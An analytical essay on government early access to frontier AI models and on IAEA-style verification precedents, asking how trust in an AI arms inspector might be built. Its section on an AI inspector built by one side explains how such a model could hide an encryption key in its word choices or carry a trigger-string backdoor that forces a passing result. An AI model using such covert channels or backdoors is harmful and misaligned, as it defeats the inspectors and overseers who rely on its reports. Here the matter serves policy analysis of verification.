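The order leaves agencies and the developer to settle much of what agencies may do during those 30 days. Agencies can assess the model's cyber capabilities and help the developer choose which trusted partners get it next. They could presumably also use it to look for weaknesses in government networks, since other parts of the order direct them to strengthen those networks and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. But a developer's conditions on confidentiality and use could limit this.

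Agencies are not allowed to block the release, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that developers keep control of the timing. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, is less sure that participation will stay purely voluntary, because officials might use the review to extract concessions.

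If the scheme had existed earlier in the year and Anthropic had used the full 30 days, the government could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's own staff and about three months before CISA got access. Under this scheme, a government could get a model fairly soon after the developer's staff, at least if the developer plans to release it. If a company kept a model internal, there would be no release date to count back from.

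An earlier draft of the order provided for 90 days. Trump refused to sign it, and CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* says he was concerned that it would get "in the way" of America's lead over China. Anthropic's staff first had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its release on 7 April. If the government's 90 days had started when internal use did, Anthropic could not have given the model to its partners until 25 May, while a 30-day period would have ended before the April release.

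The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to issue guidance through CISA within 30 days, partly to help other agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA apparently did not yet have full access to Mythos Preview on the day Trump signed the order. The order may have helped CISA get the model soon afterwards, but Anthropic was expanding its programme at the same time, so the order's effect is hard to isolate.

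### A framework that stayed secret

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but also gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August the White House discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

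CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. Altman nonetheless said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". This suggests that the framework was in use within about a month of its completion, although outsiders can't tell what the reviewers looked for or how long they had the model.

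The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when the legal website Lawfare published Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*. The article lists unresolved questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the text and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. No version of the framework is known to have been published since.

The last question affects coordination between governments. If the framework prevented such sharing, Britain's AI Security Institute might not get the next such model as early as it got Mythos Preview. The American and British governments would then find it harder to agree on how dangerous a new model is, because only one would have tested it. Keeping the cyber tests secret may be sensible, since details could help an attacker, but a foreign government has little reason to trust a review whose standards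 it can't see.

The administration has since been more open about its separate accord with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of December, and minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. The accord does not settle which agencies get early access to new models.

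Some of this may become compulsory. A task force that Trump created on 4 October has 120 days to deliver its recommendations, until about 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, told an interviewer that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports from AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

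The government also showed that it could stop a release without waiting for any framework. Anthropic had produced a new model in two forms, including Fable 5, a general-use version with safeguards to block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, the other version, Mythos 5, had the relevant safeguards lifted and was for a small group of trusted partners. Over a weekend in mid-June, the US government effectively banned both through export controls, according to Defense One. The ban caused an uproar among people working on AI and cybersecurity.

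In this case, the government slowed a developer, which fits the view that authority and political will matter more than tools. It used powers it already had and didn't need an AI system to verify anything or a rival to agree. It acted about two weeks after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

But the restriction has the same weakness as Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities from the public. If Anthropic's staff could keep using Mythos 5, the restriction delayed only outside users, including any foreign ministry that had begun testing Fable 5 on public treaty texts.

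The restriction was also brief. To change which strategy comes first in the starting example, a government would have to block access to a new model for more than 11 months, even for the developer's own staff, despite opposition from companies and customers who wanted the model back.

### Access for cyber defence only

Agencies and companies wanted Mythos Preview for security work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says many partners use it to write fixes for software flaws and to check new software before release. The model finds flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them, so an organisation with access still has much of the work to do. CISA would have faced the same problem on a larger scale, because security teams at banks and power plants look to it for advice on which threats to address first.

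None of the reports describes an agency using the model to prepare for a negotiation. Anthropic's terms restricted its partners to using the model for cybersecurity. If the treaty office had received the model on the same terms, it could have searched its own software for flaws, but not compared forty governments' comments on a draft clause. For that, it would have needed different terms and approval to put the comments into the model.

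The nine-week wait is also a poor guide to how long an ordinary agency would take to get an ordinary model. Mythos Preview had the attention of the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, which is rare for software, and the threat of cyberattacks gave officials a reason to hurry. But its developer was suing the government and choosing customers one by one, which is also unusual and slowed things down. A State Department office buying a model on general sale would avoid those two problems, but it would still face the usual budget and security checks, without White House pressure to speed them up.

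## How international bodies come to accept a new tool

A US agency can approve an AI model without asking any other country, but a tool that several countries rely on needs the consent of each, and the slowest may hold up the rest. Rivals are especially hard to satisfy. If two rivals agree to limit large training runs and want an AI system to inspect each other's data centres, the country under inspection has to believe that the system won't pass its secrets to the other side, and the country receiving the result has to believe that nobody has tampered with the system. Each will also want to know that the system doesn't favour its rival, particularly if the rival built it.

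Delegations can judge an AI-drafted clause by reading it, but they usually can't check an inspection result that way because much of the evidence behind it is secret.

According to Carlson (2019), experts and diplomats generally want as many countries as possible to take part in verifying nuclear disarmament, partly because countries without nuclear weapons would otherwise doubt the result. The main objection is that sensitive information could spread to more people. Official documents show that nuclear inspectors have worked on both concerns for decades.

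### Environmental sampling after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Until 1991, its inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear activities in Iraq, and the agency needed a way to look for such activities elsewhere.

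Environmental sampling was one answer. Any plant that handles uranium or plutonium releases tiny traces of it, however careful the staff are. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles whose isotopes show what kind of work was done there. If a government says that a building has never held enriched uranium, but the laboratory finds enriched particles from it, the discrepancy needs to be explained.

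Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, was already addressing its Board of Governors about the lessons of Iraq in September 1991, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1994). In February 1992 the Board, on which member states sit, confirmed that the agency had to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. According to IAEA officials Pellaud and Hooper, the agency carried out technical studies in 1992 and launched a reform programme in July 1993. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) lists the 12 sampling trials the agency then ran in 11 countries, starting in Sweden in September 1993.

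In March 1995 the Board endorsed the programme's general direction but approved no specific measure. According to an oral history from PNNL, a US national laboratory, the chairman said this explicitly in the summary. In June the Board took note of the IAEA's plan to start sampling, on the understanding that the agency would consult individual states about the details. The agency began taking samples under the new programme in early 1996.

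| Period | Main activity | Length | Engineering or consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1991 – September 1993 | Studies, advice and requests from the Board | 24 months | Both |
| September 1993 – March 1995 | Field trials | 18 months | Mainly engineering |
| March – June 1995 | Board debates | 3 months | Consent |
| June 1995 – early 1996 | Consulting states, training inspectors, building a laboratory | About 8 months | Both |

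The process took about four and a half years, of which only 18 months was mainly engineering. Even the trials helped win consent, because the host countries could see how inspectors handled the samples.

### Why the agency could start without a new treaty

The trials also solved a legal problem. The agency's existing agreements let inspectors use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". Once the trials showed that sampling worked, the agency could argue that it needed no new permission to take samples where its inspectors already had access.

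The agency did need new permission to take samples anywhere else. It showed the Board a draft protocol in December 1995 and a revised draft early in 1996. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996), representatives of 61 states began going through the text article by article in July and planned to meet again on 1 October. By then more than five years had passed since Blix's address. The cloths and laboratories were the same in both cases, so the extra delay came almost entirely from waiting for states to consent.

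States worried about secrecy and fairness. To protect secrets, the agency replaced the names of sampling sites with codes. It sent parts of some samples to several laboratories and mixed in control samples, so no single laboratory could decide the result or easily fake it. Experts from member states reviewed these procedures in December 1995 and agreed that they would work. Brazil, which thought some of the other proposals too intrusive, told the Board that sampling could be one of the most useful tools, but that a sample should not count as indisputable proof.

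Fairness was harder to settle, because the new measures applied to countries that had given up nuclear weapons. In March 1995 the governor from the Philippines asked for the chairman's summary to include a request for a paper on whether the measures could also apply to nuclear-armed states and countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States proposed a vote, delegates questioned whether the rules allowed one, and the chairman suspended the meeting for 40 minutes. The summary did not include the request. An AI treaty could provoke the same complaint if inspectors visited data centres in some countries but not in others.

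The agency could also offer countries the prospect of less work in return. Sweden and Finland, which tested a wider package of measures, estimated that it would cut their own inspection work by 20%.

The 1990s timetable may be optimistic for AI, because the IAEA already had inspectors, a Board and a safeguards system more than 30 years old. An agreement to limit training runs would have to create most of this. But its drafters could copy the clause on technically feasible methods, so that inspectors could adopt a better AI tool after successful trials without asking every government to ratify a new text.

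### Desk work needs less consent

An international body can use some tools without entering anyone's buildings. In 1995 the IAEA was adding software that searched large volumes of text for key words, to help it notice activities governments had not declared. It expected to need three specialists and about $300,000 a year. It saw no need for new legal authority, because its agreements already required it to draw conclusions from the information it had.

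An AI model that reads scientific papers and procurement records would do this job in a more sophisticated way. As with the African climate negotiators' use of AI in Bonn, no government would have to accept an AI system's judgment on whether that government had broken an agreement.

Governments ask questions when a new method of analysis might affect how inspectors treat them. In 2013 the IAEA reported on a new concept for planning and carrying out safeguards for each state as a whole. Member states asked for clarification, even though the concept stayed within the existing legal framework, and after consultations the IAEA (2014) published a supplementary document. If the IAEA had used an AI model to help decide which countries deserved a closer look, member states would probably have asked who trained it and on what data.

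### A device with one red or green light

Checking that a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead requires more trust than taking a dust sample from a windowsill. An inspector can identify plutonium inside a sealed container by measuring its gamma rays, but the full measurement could reveal details of the weapon's design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only whether the object passes.

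In 2005 the UK offered to work with other countries on verification, and in 2007 it began research with Norway, according to *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012). The two countries designed an information barrier together, and each built a prototype. A green light meant the container held the declared material, and a red light meant it held none or too little. The device then deleted everything it had measured.

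A later version tests whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. If the threshold were 10 to 1, for example, the light would be green for both 12 to 1 and 20 to 1, so the inspector would learn only that the ratio was above 10 to 1.

Both prototypes worked in a June 2009 exercise in which the countries swapped roles and used radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead. But Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) discloses that the participants only pretended to carry out the checks that would have made the equipment trustworthy. The team tested the device on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and improved its accuracy. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes it as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

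By then, two friendly countries had spent eight years working on a device with a single light. They wanted to learn how to build trust in equipment rather than to deploy it quickly, so the project is better evidence of how hard the problem is than of how long a determined effort would take. In a later exercise, participants in IPNDV, an international partnership on disarmament verification, were more hopeful. They concluded that information barriers and similar methods should make multinational monitoring possible, though tough challenges remain.

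### Certification and authentication

The host and the inspector need opposite assurances about the same device. To certify it, the host must be satisfied that it contains no hidden recorder or transmitter and won't reveal more than the two sides agreed. To authenticate it, the inspector must be satisfied that it is genuine and that the host hasn't rigged it to give a passing result.

The host and the inspector both want to check the equipment, but each one's check makes the other's harder. A host will not let foreign equipment into a weapons plant unless it can examine or supply the equipment itself, which gives it a chance to tamper. An inspector would like to take the device home afterwards and dismantle it, but by then it may contain secrets. In the British–Norwegian design, the inspector could examine every module after use except the one that had processed the data.

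Spare parts help the inspector detect tampering. The host supplies identical modules, and the inspector can ask for any of them to be swapped and take the originals away for checking. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a module, and the inspector picks one at random to use and dismantles the other nine. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspector uses it and finds nothing wrong with the rest. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspector is certain to dismantle at least one. This assumes the inspector can recognise a rigged module.

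The UK-Norway Initiative (2016) tried to build joint confidence by having both sides design the hardware and software together. The team wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. The IAEA met a simpler form of the problem in 1996, when it tested cameras that sent pictures by satellite from a Swiss nuclear site to Vienna. The agency needed to know that the pictures were authentic, and the Swiss needed them encrypted so that nobody else could see them.

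A device that passes both checks can still mislead inspectors. In a 2010 exercise, security rules kept the inspectors from seeing building plans or learning how the containers were made. They couldn't tell whether the host might fool the detector, and they left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

### An AI inspector built by one side

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak. The idea is attractive because an AI inspector's memory, unlike a human's, could be wiped after it had read a company's code and training records and reported whether a run had broken the limit.

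Suppose an American company builds such an inspector and China agrees to let it examine a data centre. China would have to certify the inspector. A written report would be risky, because an AI could hide information in its choice of words. If a report had 128 places where either of two words would read naturally, those choices could carry a 128-bit encryption key without any reader noticing. China might therefore insist that the inspector report only a red or green light, and that it run on Chinese computers with no outside connection.

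The United States then has to authenticate an inspector that runs on China's machines. It can compute a digital fingerprint of the inspector's weights, which would change if anyone altered them. But it would also have to trust the computer that produced the fingerprint and know that the records were complete. China could show the inspector accurate records from one set of chips while the forbidden run took place on another.

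When the same inspector visits an American data centre, China has the opposite worry. The fingerprint shows that the model is the one both sides agreed to use, but not what it will do. The model's builder might have trained it to show green whenever the records contain a secret string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so Chinese testers would never find the right one by guessing. Engineers can read every line of a short program that compares two isotopes, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way.

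The two countries could instead each bring their own model and run both on the same records. This resembles the IAEA's practice of sending parts of a sample to different laboratories. If each model wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs, and their errors are independent, between them they will flag 9.75% of innocent runs. People would have to investigate all of these, and might see secrets while doing so. Acting only when both models flag a run would cut false alarms to 0.25%, but each country could then block any investigation of its own runs by building a model that never flags them.

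A narrower tool would be easier to accept. Counting chips or measuring a building's power use requires little access to secrets, and simple software can do it. AI could help people write and check that software, and neither side would have to trust a model's judgement during the inspection.

If a shared AI inspector took as long as environmental sampling did, it would be ready 53 months after models became capable of the work. In the starting example, alignment research is usable at month 13 and a government's own coordination tools at month 24. AI could shorten the delay by speeding up the engineering, but each government would still have to decide whether to trust the inspector.

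### Monitoring without the other side's approval

Some agreements don't need a shared tool, because countries can watch each other with their own satellites and intelligence services and use any AI they like to analyse what they collect. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own monitoring in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of monitoring.

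Monitoring from a distance works best for things that are visible from outside. In the IAEA's trials, samples taken some distance away could reveal that a nuclear site existed, but samples from in or near a building showed much more precisely what had happened there. Similarly, satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

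*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a world in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It warns that this arrangement would be stable only if countries could monitor those projects. Today's training runs are probably visible enough, but that could change. Companies' security would also have to stop terrorists from stealing models while still letting rival governments follow the companies' progress, so a government that improved its companies' security could make its rival more nervous.

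### Agreements between two states

Two states can agree to inspections without waiting for an international body. From 1993 to 2013, the United States bought reactor fuel that Russia had made by diluting highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons. The agreement between the former enemies let the Americans monitor the dilution. However, Russia had a commercial reason to cooperate because it was selling the fuel, and monitoring dilution probably reveals less than monitoring the dismantling of a warhead.

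The dialogue between the United States and China could in principle produce a similar agreement on AI, perhaps starting with a count of chips at a few large sites, but other countries might not believe the result. Norway and the United Kingdom expect the wider world to have more confidence in a process that many countries helped develop than in a strictly bilateral one. That confidence matters less if the United States and China mainly want to reassure each other.

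### What a crisis can speed up

A crisis can make governments act faster, as happened with Iraq. The Board confirmed the agency's duty to look for undeclared material only five months after Blix's address in September 1991. But regular sampling began four years after that decision, so the crisis led to agreement on the goal much faster than it led to a tool that states would accept.

A country that wants to prove its innocence can speed up acceptance further. When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had to convince others that it had declared all its nuclear material. The IAEA was still planning its reforms when it carried out a series of inspections there in the spring and summer of 1993 to check this, and it later cited the country's cooperation as a model. South Africa also hosted a sampling trial in April 1994, almost two years before regular sampling began.

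A government whose AI company had caused a serious accident might make a similar offer to its rivals. The rivals could send human inspectors at once, but an AI inspector would be of little use to them unless both sides had already tested it.
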